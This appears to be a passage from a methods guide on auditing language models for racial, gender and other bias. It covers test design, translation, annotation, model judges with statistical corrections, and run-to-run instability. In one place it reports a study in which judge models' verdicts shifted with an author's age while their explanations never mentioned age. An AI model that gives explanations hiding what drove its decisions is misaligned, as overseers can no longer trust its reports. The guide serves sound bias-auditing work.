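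During the pilot, the auditor should also use separate calls to check which group the model infers from each prompt. In the tests by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for 36% of prompts with Black-associated names from one list and 9% of prompts with Black-associated names from another. A contrast near zero on the second list could mean that the model treats the groups equally or that it rarely detected the signal. The guesses are only a rough guide, as OLMo2's reaction to dialect shows.

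### Real, expert-written and generated material

Real documents have the variety and untidiness that a deployed system will meet, but they also contain clues about the people who wrote them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence from nine open-weight models that the prose of résumés reveals demographic identity even after identifying details are removed. If a résumé mentions a historically Black college, adding a White-associated name creates conflicting signals about race. Removing every such clue solves this problem but makes the résumé less realistic.

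Material written by experts gives the auditor more control. Nair and colleagues wrote descriptions of Indian technology workers and varied their qualifications in planned steps. Their 18 profiles of new graduates combined six engineering colleges with three levels of grades. For questions about job offers, they set the offer at 70%, 100% or 130% of the market rate, based on real pay data. Current employees of the companies checked that the descriptions of good and bad performance were plausible.

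The disadvantage is that experts can write only a limited amount. The 39,150 prompts in RupeeBias come from 81 basic profiles, all in technology. Adding identities or ways of asking does not add careers. Nair and colleagues found that the models' figures differed by 20.2% on average between prompts that differed only in the stated identity. Because they averaged the size of each difference and ignored its direction, some of that 20.2% may be ordinary variation in the models' answers.

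Experts can also check material they did not write. The health questions in the studies by Tonneau and Weeber come from a collection in which doctors had confirmed that the right advice did not depend on the user's group.

Generated templates are the cheapest way to cover many situations. A template is a text with a gap for the cue, and a language model can write thousands of them. The main doubt is whether a model treats such text the same way as real text.

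### Testing generated text on a large scale

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) used generated templates to produce 1.9 billion data points. It tested how models treat politicians, countries and companies, but the method would also work with applicants' names.

The researchers first assembled the names, including those of 984 politicians and 1,200 companies. They then chose four tasks for each kind of name, such as judging whether a country is credible in diplomacy or whether a company is a financial risk. For each task, GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences in which the text alone determined the answer. In one example, country X has announced an ambitious plan, but its claims about funding don't hold up when partners try to verify them. The correct label is "not credible", whether X is Sweden or Algeria.

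Finally, the researchers put each name into every sentence written for its tasks and ran the completed sentences through 16 models, in three languages and with four versions of the instructions. The politicians and companies alone account for about 1.7 billion data points (2,184 names × 4,000 sentences × 16 × 3 × 4). Most of the scale therefore comes from reusing about 12,000 different sentences, and that number is a better guide to how many situations the audit covers.

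To score a name in a sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues give each label a weight, with higher weights for better outcomes. They multiply each weight by the probability that the model gives to the label and add the results to get a raw score, s. They then compare s with the scores of all the other names in the same sentence:

δ = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average raw score across names and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. The bias score for a name is the average of δ over all sentences.

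The table shows an invented example with three countries and two sentences. "Credible" has a weight of +1 and "not credible" −1, so a 30% probability of "credible" gives a raw score of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 (not credible): probability of "credible" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| Raw score s | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.60 | 0.163 |
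| Normalised score δ | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 | | |
| Sentence 2 (credible): probability of "credible" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | | |
| Raw score s | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.082 |
| Normalised score δ | 0 | +1.22 | −1.22 | | |
| Bias score (average of δ) | +0.61 | +0.61 | −1.22 | | |

Every country rightly scores badly in the first sentence and well in the second. Normalising removes this effect of the sentence and leaves only the differences between countries, but it hides how large those differences are. Country C gets −1.22 in both sentences, although the raw scores are twice as spread out in the first. The model also labels all three countries correctly in both sentences, so the flip rate is zero despite C's poor bias score. An auditor who uses this method should therefore also report the raw differences and the flip rate.

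The scores are also relative. They always average zero across the names, so some names will score below zero if the model distinguishes between them at all. Adding or removing names changes the scores of the others.

The researchers tested whether generated sentences give the same results as real ones. They took news sentences, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements and replaced the original name in each with a blank. They then generated a matching set of sentences for each source, scored the same names on both sets, and correlated the scores. For two versions of Llama-3-70B, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 across sources and languages.

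This is good evidence that generated text can reproduce the order in which a model favours well-known names. It is weaker evidence about the size of the bias, because two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even when one is twice as large as the other. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten the real sentences to remove details such as gender and place, which may have made them more like the generated ones. The check covered politicians, parties, companies and news sources, which models have learned a lot about. A first name on a résumé is a much weaker signal, so an audit of hiring should repeat the check with real résumés.

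In the full audit, models tended to favour left-wing over right-wing politicians and Western countries over poorer ones. All 16 models were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, because testing commercial models on this scale would have cost too much. Every task involved classifying single sentences, so the results may not apply to long documents or free text. GPT-5.1 wrote all the templates and proposed the tasks and the list of companies, so any blind spot it has could affect the whole audit. Having a second model write half the templates would be a cheap way to test for that.

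### Translating the test

Translating an audit can make the effects of the translator's choices look like effects of the language. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested the political neutrality of 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten that were meant to be neutral. They trained a simple classifier to separate the passages for and against the position, then used it to place the neutral passages between them.

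Language and its interaction with topic accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, compared with 12% for everything related to the choice of model. However, only 12% of the total variation was systematic. The rest was within combinations of these factors, mostly because the ten prompts were worded differently. No language's passages fell consistently to one side, so an auditor could not correct for language with a single adjustment.

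To keep the translation small enough to check, the researchers built every prompt from short phrases. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 1,770 of them from English. Two other models translated the phrases back, and a third rated how well each matched the original, giving 88.9% the top rating. The checks jointly flagged 124 phrases, of which 94 were words such as "supporting" or "questioning" that set the stance of the passage. Errors in these words are the most serious, because a mistranslated "questioning" could turn an argument against a policy into a neutral one and shift the whole scale. Swahili had the most flagged phrases. Human reviewers had not finished examining the flagged phrases, so the number of real errors is unknown.

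Requiring the back-translation to match the English exactly would have been too strict. A Spanish word for "supporting" that comes back as "in favor of" is a good translation.

Amayuelas and colleagues had only one translation per language, so they compared synonyms within a language to estimate how much a different translation might matter. Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Word choice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect of language, but it could explain a substantial part. A second, independent translation would test this directly.

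Test prompts in code-mixed language are better written directly than translated. Nair and colleagues had a bilingual speaker write prompts in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online, and had two others check them for fluency and meaning.

Models can also answer in the wrong language. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a collection of about 350,000 generated stories, uses an automatic filter to exclude stories that are not in the intended language. An auditor who does this should report how many answers were excluded for each group, because uneven exclusions could create or hide a gap between groups.

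### Finding local stereotypes

An American bias test still measures American stereotypes even when it is translated perfectly. One solution is to start from local categories. RupeeBias includes 24 caste, 12 religious and 30 regional identities, taken mainly from earlier Indian research, and takes its disability categories from Indian law.

Another solution is to look for stereotypes in what the models write. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, asked 23 models for short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as being religious or having a low income, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. The model invented everything else. Combining 79 facts with 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model and language, or about 650,000 in total. Native speakers translated all the prompt material by hand.

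Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's age, gender, occupation and other details, 19 attributes in all. The researchers looked for details that appeared unusually often with a given fact, using a ratio called lift:

lift = P(detail, given the fact) / P(detail)

If 10% of all characters do manual work but 25% of rural characters do, the lift is 2.5. Le Jeune and colleagues kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580. Many were harmless, such as older characters being retired. Others were recognisable stereotypes, such as Jewish characters working in finance, an association that appeared in stories by 12 of the 23 models.

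British raters judged which associations were harmful. In a typical model, about half of the harmful ones appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. For example, stories in English tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated, and stories linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries.

Some of this variation may be due to chance. Each model wrote only 36 stories per fact in each language, so a moderate association could pass the threshold in one language and narrowly miss it in another. The British raters may also have missed stereotypes that are offensive elsewhere. Because the researchers relied on native speakers, the ten languages include none from sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia.

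Elbouanani and colleagues found much less variation between languages. English produced larger bias scores than Russian or Chinese, but the same kinds of politicians, countries and companies did well or badly in all three. The two results are compatible because Elbouanani and colleagues used translated sentences about world-famous names and allowed only a few labels, whereas a model writing a story can draw on any associations the language carries. Testing each language separately is therefore more important when auditing free text than when auditing simple classifications.

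### Test items in training data

Models learn from public text, which may include published tests, so a model may have learned the expected answers to a fixed question set. A correspondence experiment is less vulnerable because a single résumé has no correct answer to memorise. But a model might still recognise names such as Lakisha and Jamal as part of a test, because they appear in the title of the best-known study in the field. The auditor can check for this by including less famous names with similar associations and comparing the results.

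Morla and colleagues use two other safeguards. They keep part of their test unpublished and release a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint, that lets outsiders audit the hidden part without seeing it. If a model does much better on the public part, a likely reason is that it saw those items in training. They also put a canary, an unusual marker, in the test files. A model that can reproduce the marker has probably trained on those files. Failing to reproduce it proves little, since the test items could have reached the training data without the marker.

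Publishing a method for making new items also helps. Amayuelas and colleagues combined five sentence patterns, five aspects of each topic and five stance words to get 125 possible prompts for each topic and side. They used ten at a time, so a later auditor can draw prompts that no one has used before.

### Checks before the first call

Errors in the test data are cheapest to fix before any model has answered. For the running example, the auditor can make these checks:

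1. Use a program to list every difference between prompts that should differ only in the name. Tonneau and colleagues did this for all 14,440 pairs of standard and AAVE questions and found that every number had survived the rewriting.
2. Ask people who know the groups to read the cues. A native speaker of AAVE reviewed all 546 phrases from which those questions were built and corrected two.
3. Search the résumés for pronouns, colleges, clubs and birthplaces that could contradict or reinforce the name.
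4. Count the combinations of name, résumé and question wording to confirm that none is missing or duplicated. If the budget forces the auditor to drop some, the rest must still be balanced between the groups.
5. Run the analysis on invented answers. A rule that says yes to the first 100 résumés and no to the rest, whatever the name, must give a contrast of exactly zero. The same invented answers can show whether the analysis recovers a planted gap of one percentage point.
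6. Save the final prompts with a date and a digital fingerprint, so that any later change is visible.

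## Labelling open-ended answers

The running example needs no labelling because a parser, a short program, can extract the yes or no from the model's output. Labels are necessary when the outcome depends on what a text means, such as whether a story demeans its main character, whether advice is less useful to one group, or whether a model justifies a rejection with a stereotype. Labelling adds cost and errors, so it makes sense only when the question cannot be answered with output that a parser can read.

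Even with a parser, auditors need a rule for answers it can't read. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about short texts and treated refusals and unreadable answers as missing. Most models answered nearly every question in the experiment on names, but Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 69.6%, because safety filtering blocked questions about negative traits. As with answers in the wrong language, auditors should count refusals separately for each group.

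### Writing a codebook

A codebook defines each label and gives examples and rules for borderline cases. Annotators will have different ideas of harm, so "Does the letter mention a weakness that the résumé does not support?" is a better question than "Is this letter harmful?" because they can check the answer against the text.

Disagreements between graders can reveal rules missing from their instructions. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness gives a model two opposing requests, such as an essay for each party's health policy, and a second model grades the pair of answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and did not do what the user had asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded such pairs as failures. A rule that an answer must attempt the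 task would probably have settled many of these disagreements.

A pilot reveals gaps in the codebook early. At least two annotators label the same 50 or so answers independently, discuss their disagreements and revise the codebook. They should then test the new version on fresh answers, because they have already agreed on labels for the old ones.

### Measuring agreement

The share of answers that two annotators label alike can look impressive when one label is very common. Two annotators who each mark 90% of answers harmless at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

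κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement is what chance would produce.

The same statistic can compare a person's labels with those of a model judge, a language model that labels another model's answers. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) reports this comparison for 720 answers, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and three possible labels.

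| Human label | Judge: equal | Judge: privileged | Judge: marginalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 409 | 3 | 3 |
| Privileged | 1 | 229 | 2 |
| Marginalized | 0 | 0 | 73 |

The judge and the human annotator agreed on 711 answers, or 98.8%. Expected chance agreement was 44.3%, so kappa is 0.978. The table also shows the direction of the errors, which kappa does not measure. The judge applied "marginalized" to five answers too many and never missed one. Five errors hardly matter here, but in a larger audit a one-sided pattern could produce a gap. The human labels all came from one of the paper's authors, who could not see the judge's labels but knew the study's hypotheses. Several annotators without that knowledge would have provided a stronger check.

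### Choosing annotators

Annotators' views affect their labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), crowd workers' political ideology was noticeably associated with whether they labelled an election post as speculation, although most associations between demographics and labels were small. Auditors should include annotators from the groups concerned, who may recognise an insult that others miss.

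However, members of a group often disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about sets of 100 posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. The questions included whether the annotator would report the post as hate speech. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, so the annotators agreed little more than chance would predict.

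Some of this disagreement may come from the study's design, since the researchers gave annotators no training and the posts often lacked clues about who was speaking to whom. But in interviews, annotators also traced their judgments to personal history, which no codebook can standardise. Only 21 of the 54 people who signed up finished the task, so an auditor who needs 20 annotators from a group should invite many more.

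Disagreement that remains after annotators have trained on a clear codebook may be a finding. Suppose four of five Black annotators call an answer demeaning and only one of ten others does. A majority vote would record the answer as not demeaning. The auditor should instead keep every label, along with an anonymous code for the annotator and any background they agreed to share, and report results for each group.

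### What a crowd can overlook

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026), a large study, shows how people's own stereotypes can affect their judgments of bias. The researchers had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, gender identities and political ideologies. In each everyday scenario, 20 characters per group chose between two reasonable actions. The atlas contains 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. Because the researchers generated new scenarios when the first attempt produced no difference, this number does not measure how common such differences are.

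The researchers then showed 500 US adults pairs of cases, drawn from 306 of the scenarios, and asked which one in each pair deserved a review for bias. The participants made 8,010 choices. On pairs repeated to measure agreement, participants chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The pooled choices still contained some information, since 70 cases ranked clearly above or below the rest, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

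Some participants passed over a difference because it matched what they already believed. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this portrayed women as fearful, while another thought it fitted how women behave. In another scenario, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. That case ranked 276th of 306, although portraying a whole group as identical is a typical sign of stereotyping.

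A low ranking from a general crowd is therefore weak evidence that an output is harmless. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping dissenting views and deliberately including the communities the cases portray. Their participants also ranked cases without a codebook, which makes agreement harder than it is when people apply a defined label.

### How OpenAI used a model judge

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's 2024 study of user names in ChatGPT, was an early large-scale use of a model judge with human checks. Its design is still useful, although the models are now old.

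For each request, the researchers generated a pair of answers, for example one for a user with a woman's name and one for a user with a man's name. They gave both answers to a judge model, GPT-4o, which chose one of three options: giving answer 1 to a woman and answer 2 to a man would be a harmful stereotype, doing the reverse would be a harmful stereotype, or neither would be. At first, the researchers told the judge which group each answer was for. It labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem. The researchers also ran each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results.

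The researchers then had to allow for chance. One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a chatbot picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will have education projects for the woman and engineering projects for the man, and another quarter will have the opposite. The study subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this case.

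To check the judge, the researchers compared its ratings with crowd workers' average ratings on a small set of answer pairs (50 for gender). For each racial comparison, half the workers identified with one group and half with the other. The table shows the correlations for this judge and for two judges from other companies.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
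| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

A judge that works well for gender may therefore work poorly for ethnicity. If GPT-4o labels few harmful stereotypes about Hispanic users, there may be few, or it may miss some that people would label as harmful. The Llama judge's correlation for the Hispanic comparison was twice GPT-4o's, although most of the table supports the study's conclusion that judges from other companies did not agree substantially better with people. These figures are rough because there were so few pairs, but they are a good reason to test several judges on each group before choosing one.

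### A gap that does not exist

Even an accurate judge can create a false difference between groups if it makes more errors on answers about one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes 10,000 answers about group A and 10,000 about group B, and 10% of each are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers for both groups, but it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers about group A and 10% of those about group B, perhaps because the answers about group B mention discrimination more often. It would then label 13.5% of the answers about group A and 18% of those about group B as harmful, although the true rates are equal.

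| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless answers | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 450 | 900 |
| Rate that the judge reports | 13.5% | 18.0% |

The judge's labels give a gap of 4.5 percentage points when the true gap is zero. With this many answers, the usual 95% interval would extend about one point either way, so the false gap would look highly significant. Collecting more answers would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

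This problem is hard to detect from the judge's overall accuracy. The judge correctly labels 94.5% of the answers about group A and 90% of those about group B, so its accuracy across both groups is a reassuring 92%. Auditors rarely look for such differences. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies that used model judges. Of these, 36 reported no test of the judge for any kind of bias, and only one tested for demographic bias.

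### Correcting the estimate with human labels

The remedy is to have human annotators label a random sample of answers about each group. The sample has to include answers the judge did not flag, so that annotators can find harmful ones it missed. Annotators should not see the judge's labels.

Suppose they label 400 answers per group and find 40 harmful ones in each. The judge flagged 36 of those 40 for both groups, so it catches 90%. Among the 360 harmless answers, it flagged 18 about group A (5%) and 36 about group B (10%). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that researchers have long used to correct for imperfect medical tests:

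true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

- **Group A:** (13.5% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 10%
- **Group B:** (18% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 10%

The gap disappears. If the auditor had instead estimated one false-positive rate for both groups together, using the average of 7.5% in the same formula would have given 7.3% for group A and 12.7% for group B. That gap of 5.5 points is larger than the uncorrected one.

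A judge's error rates can also differ between the models an audit compares. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges that marked two models' answers to biology questions. The judges were much better at separating right from wrong answers for one model than for the other, and applying the same correction to both models ranked the weaker one first with high confidence. An audit of five models and two groups therefore needs ten separate samples, one for each combination of model and group, unless the auditor can show that the judge's error rates are the same across the combinations.

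The final interval has to reflect sampling error. In the example, the formula above would estimate the gap to within about 4.7 points either way with 400 human labels per group. Using the 800 human labels alone would be slightly more precise, at about 4.2 points. This can happen because the formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate directly how common harmful answers are.

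A method called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, uses both kinds of information:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate for all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, and its value is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If people label 12% of the sample harmful, and the judge flags 20% of the sample but only 18% of all answers, harmful answers are probably overrepresented in the sample. With λ = 0.5, the corrected rate is 12% + 0.5 × (18% − 20%) = 11%. In the example, PPI++ would reduce the uncertainty about the gap to about 3.1 points either way.

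That is still too imprecise to detect a gap of one point, the smallest difference that matters in the running example. Reducing the uncertainty to one point would take more than 5,000 human labels per group, over half of all the answers. This is a strong reason to use yes-or-no decisions instead of open-ended answers when they can answer the question.

Every correction also depends on accurate human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if annotators make mistakes, the judge's estimated error rates measure how often it disagrees with them, not how often it is wrong. The paper's proposed fix requires knowing the annotators' error rates and assumes that their mistakes are independent of the judge's. That assumption fails when the judge reproduces a stereotype that annotators accept, as some participants in the atlas study might.

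### Do judges share the biases under test?

The main arguments for using models as judges are cost and consistency. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, found that their best automatic grader matched a small pilot group of non-experts and cost several orders of magnitude less. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of verdicts about even-handedness and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%.

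These percentages include agreement by chance, which could be high because most of the models scored around 90% or more. Anthropic also correlated the overall scores that different graders gave the six models. For even-handedness, the correlation was above 0.99 between the two Claude graders and 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For acknowledging opposing views, the correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 was only 0.76. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing views substantially more often than Opus 4.7. Results of this kind are worth confirming with another company's grader.

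Judges can also be consistent and still be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another more than with human labels. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. Le Jeune and colleagues asked 23 models and a group of people to rate how harmful various stereotypes were. The models' ratings varied less than the people's but avoided the top of the scale, so a panel of such models would agree that serious stereotypes were only moderately harmful.

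Törnberg's audit is the most direct evidence that judges share the biases under test. In the first of its two experiments, with about four million judgments, the 19 models answered 39 questions about people in short biographies that differed only in the name. Eighteen models rated people with Black-associated names as more aggressive, by 1.2 percentage points on average, and 18 rated them as less self-disciplined, by 6 points. All 19 rated them as more hireable, by 3.1 points on average.

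The second experiment compared the same message in Standard American English and in AAVE. For AAVE, the share of texts that models classified as professional was 77 percentage points lower, the share of writers they classified as hireable was 31 points lower, and the share of texts they classified as toxic was 9 points higher.

The gaps for names are small, and the one for aggression was statistically significant in only one model. The agreement among 18 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they learned from similar text. The gaps for dialect are too large to dismiss, but they come from only 35 pairs of texts, and Törnberg did not ask people to label the texts. Many people would also call AAVE less professional, since "professional" partly refers to social convention. The result for toxicity is more worrying because the paired messages had the same content.

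Törnberg warns that checking a judge against a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal such effects. This is clearly true for names. If a judge mislabels about 10% of answers, an auditor with 250 human labels per group can measure the difference between the judge's error rates for two groups only to within about five points, and so would miss a bias of one point. A gap as large as the one for professional tone would be obvious in a much smaller sample, but only if the auditor analysed the two dialects separately.

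Judges can also exaggerate a real difference. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), people rated one set of jokes 0.58 points more sensitive than another on a five-point scale, while GPT-4o's ratings differed by 1.11 points. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that judges find bias in noisy passages that contain none. A judge that works on edited text may therefore fail on social media posts.

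Asking judges to explain their labels doesn't reliably expose these problems. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), telling judges the author's age changed their verdicts, but their explanations almost never mentioned age. Telling them the author's gender had almost no effect.

A better test is a correspondence experiment on the judge. The auditor takes several thousand answers, makes two versions of each, one with a Black-associated name and one with a White-associated name, and checks whether the judge labels them differently. This needs no human labels, so the experiment can be large enough to detect a bias of one or two percentage points. It cannot detect errors that come from real differences between the answers, such as those made by a judge that flags every mention of discrimination. The human-labelled sample is used to detect those. Replacing names with a neutral placeholder before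 judging removes one source of bias, though pronouns and dialect can still reveal the group.

Model judges share the biases under test, but that does not justify relying on people alone. People have stereotypes too, and in the worked example 800 human labels were less precise alone than in combination with the judge. A model judge is worth using when the auditor has measured its errors for each group and each model, with annotators who include members of those groups. Without those measurements, a gap in the judge's labels could come from either the audited model or the judge.

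## Separating group differences from random variation

A language model given the same prompt twice can shortlist a résumé on one run and reject it on the next. Some answers will therefore change when an auditor changes the applicant's name, even if the name has no effect. Results also vary with the names and résumés the auditor happens to choose. An auditor can attribute a gap in shortlisting rates to race only if the gap is larger than these sources of variation would plausibly produce.

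### The instability floor

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the instability floor of AI agents that make clinical decisions, which is the share of cases in which an agent's answer changes when the prompt is identical. Each agent took each of 16 fictional patients from triage to final paperwork in five model calls. The study recorded six yes-or-no outcomes from each run, such as whether the agent admitted the patient.

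The study ran every case ten times and compared each run with every other, which gives 45 comparisons per case and outcome. The main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.6% to 11.7%, because the comparisons within each case reuse the same ten runs and there are only 16 independent cases.

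Few individual decisions had a floor near 8.7%. Of the 96 combinations of case and outcome, 75 had the same answer in all ten runs, so all the disagreement came from the other 21, which were borderline decisions. The floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for that caution, so the high floor may be due as much to a vague question as to an inconsistent model. An auditor who finds a high floor should check the prompt's wording before attributing the floor to random variation.

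Across six models, the noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini, were at opposite ends of that range. Each model ran at its host's default settings, which may account for some of the spread. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't assume that a floor measured on one model applies to another.

A floor estimated from only a few cases is also unreliable. In an earlier test with four cases, the main model's estimated floor was 13.6%. In a pilot with one run per prompt, Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the patient's description to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and 6 of 24 decisions changed. When they repeated the original description exactly, 5 of 24 changed. Without this repeat, the 6 changed decisions might have looked like evidence of bias.

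Many audits do not compare group differences with random variation. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, reviewed earlier studies that used the BBQ question set and found that most had never repeated the same prompt under ordinary settings.

### Temperature and voting

Setting the temperature to zero removes much of the instability, but not always all of it. Among four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, the floor fell to zero for three and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth. A model hosted by the company Groq still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons at temperature zero. Hosts process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change a close decision.

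Another option is to run each prompt several times and take the majority answer. With five runs per vote, the main model's floor fell from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). Voting quickly gives consistent answers when the model strongly favors one decision, but it helps little when the split is near 50%, and those cases cause most of the random variation.

Both methods also change the system under audit. Suppose a model shortlists a résumé 51% of the time under one name and 49% of the time under another. The gap is two points when the model samples its answers, but it grows to 100 points at temperature zero, where the model always gives the more probable answer. If the rates are instead 90% and 60%, the 30-point gap disappears at temperature zero because the model shortlists the résumé under both names. An auditor should therefore use the deployed system's settings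 and accept that results will vary between runs.

The floor has to be measured with the same configuration as the main calls. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, reports measuring the floor for Gemini 3 Flash through one hosting service and running the main tests through another. That floor is better than none, but it may be too high or too low for the main data. Providers also change their models over time, so an old floor may no longer apply.

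### Why a low flip rate does not show fairness

It is tempting to subtract the floor from the flip rate and treat the remainder as the effect of the name. The arithmetic for a yes-or-no answer shows why this fails. Let p be the probability that a model shortlists a given résumé under a White-associated name, and q the probability under a Black-associated name. The two answers differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

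expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If the auditor instead runs the White-named prompt twice, the answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For the Black-named prompt, the figure is 2q(1 − q). The average of these two floors is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the expected flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², so:

expected flip rate = average floor + (q − p)²

If p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the floors are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49. The expected flip rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50. A gap of ten percentage points, which would be very large in hiring, therefore raises the flip rate only one percentage point above the average floor. A gap of one point, the smallest that matters in the running example, would raise it by 0.01 percentage points, which no realistic audit could detect.

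A flip rate no higher than the floor therefore does not rule out serious bias. The comparison is even less reliable if the auditor measures the floor for only one group. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the floor for White-associated names is 32% and the expected flip rate is only 26%, even though the model favours one group by ten percentage points.

### Testing the direction of the flips

The flip rate is an insensitive measure of bias because it ignores which group each flip favours. Random flips should favour each group about equally often, whereas bias makes flips favour one group more often. McNemar's test tests for this imbalance by comparing the number of pairs in which only the first applicant succeeded with the number in which only the second did.

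In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 flips. If names had no effect, about 698 of them should have favoured the White-named applicant, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual number was 953, more than 13 standard deviations above that. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, although they were not entirely so because names and job postings recurred. Allowing for that is unlikely to remove so large an imbalance.

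The test needs only one answer per prompt, but many cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits of a model in which the patient's description raised the probability of an action by ten percentage points. The test detected the effect in 0.4% of simulations with 16 cases, 44% with 100 cases, and 94% with 300.

In another simulation, the description raised the model's probability by ten points in half the cases and lowered it by ten in the other half. Even with 300 cases, the test found a difference only 5% of the time, about as often as it would by chance. A hiring model that favoured Black applicants for warehouse jobs and White applicants for office jobs could pass the test for the same reason. The auditor can guard against this by choosing job types in advance and testing each one separately.

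Testing each résumé separately is less practical. In the running example, each résumé gets 40 answers per group, too few to reliably detect gaps smaller than about 30 percentage points. Repeating the prompts would help but would require proportionally more queries.

### How large a gap the audit can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would probably detect. "Probably" usually means 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two groups with n independent answers each and a shortlisting rate of r:

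minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2r(1 − r) / n)

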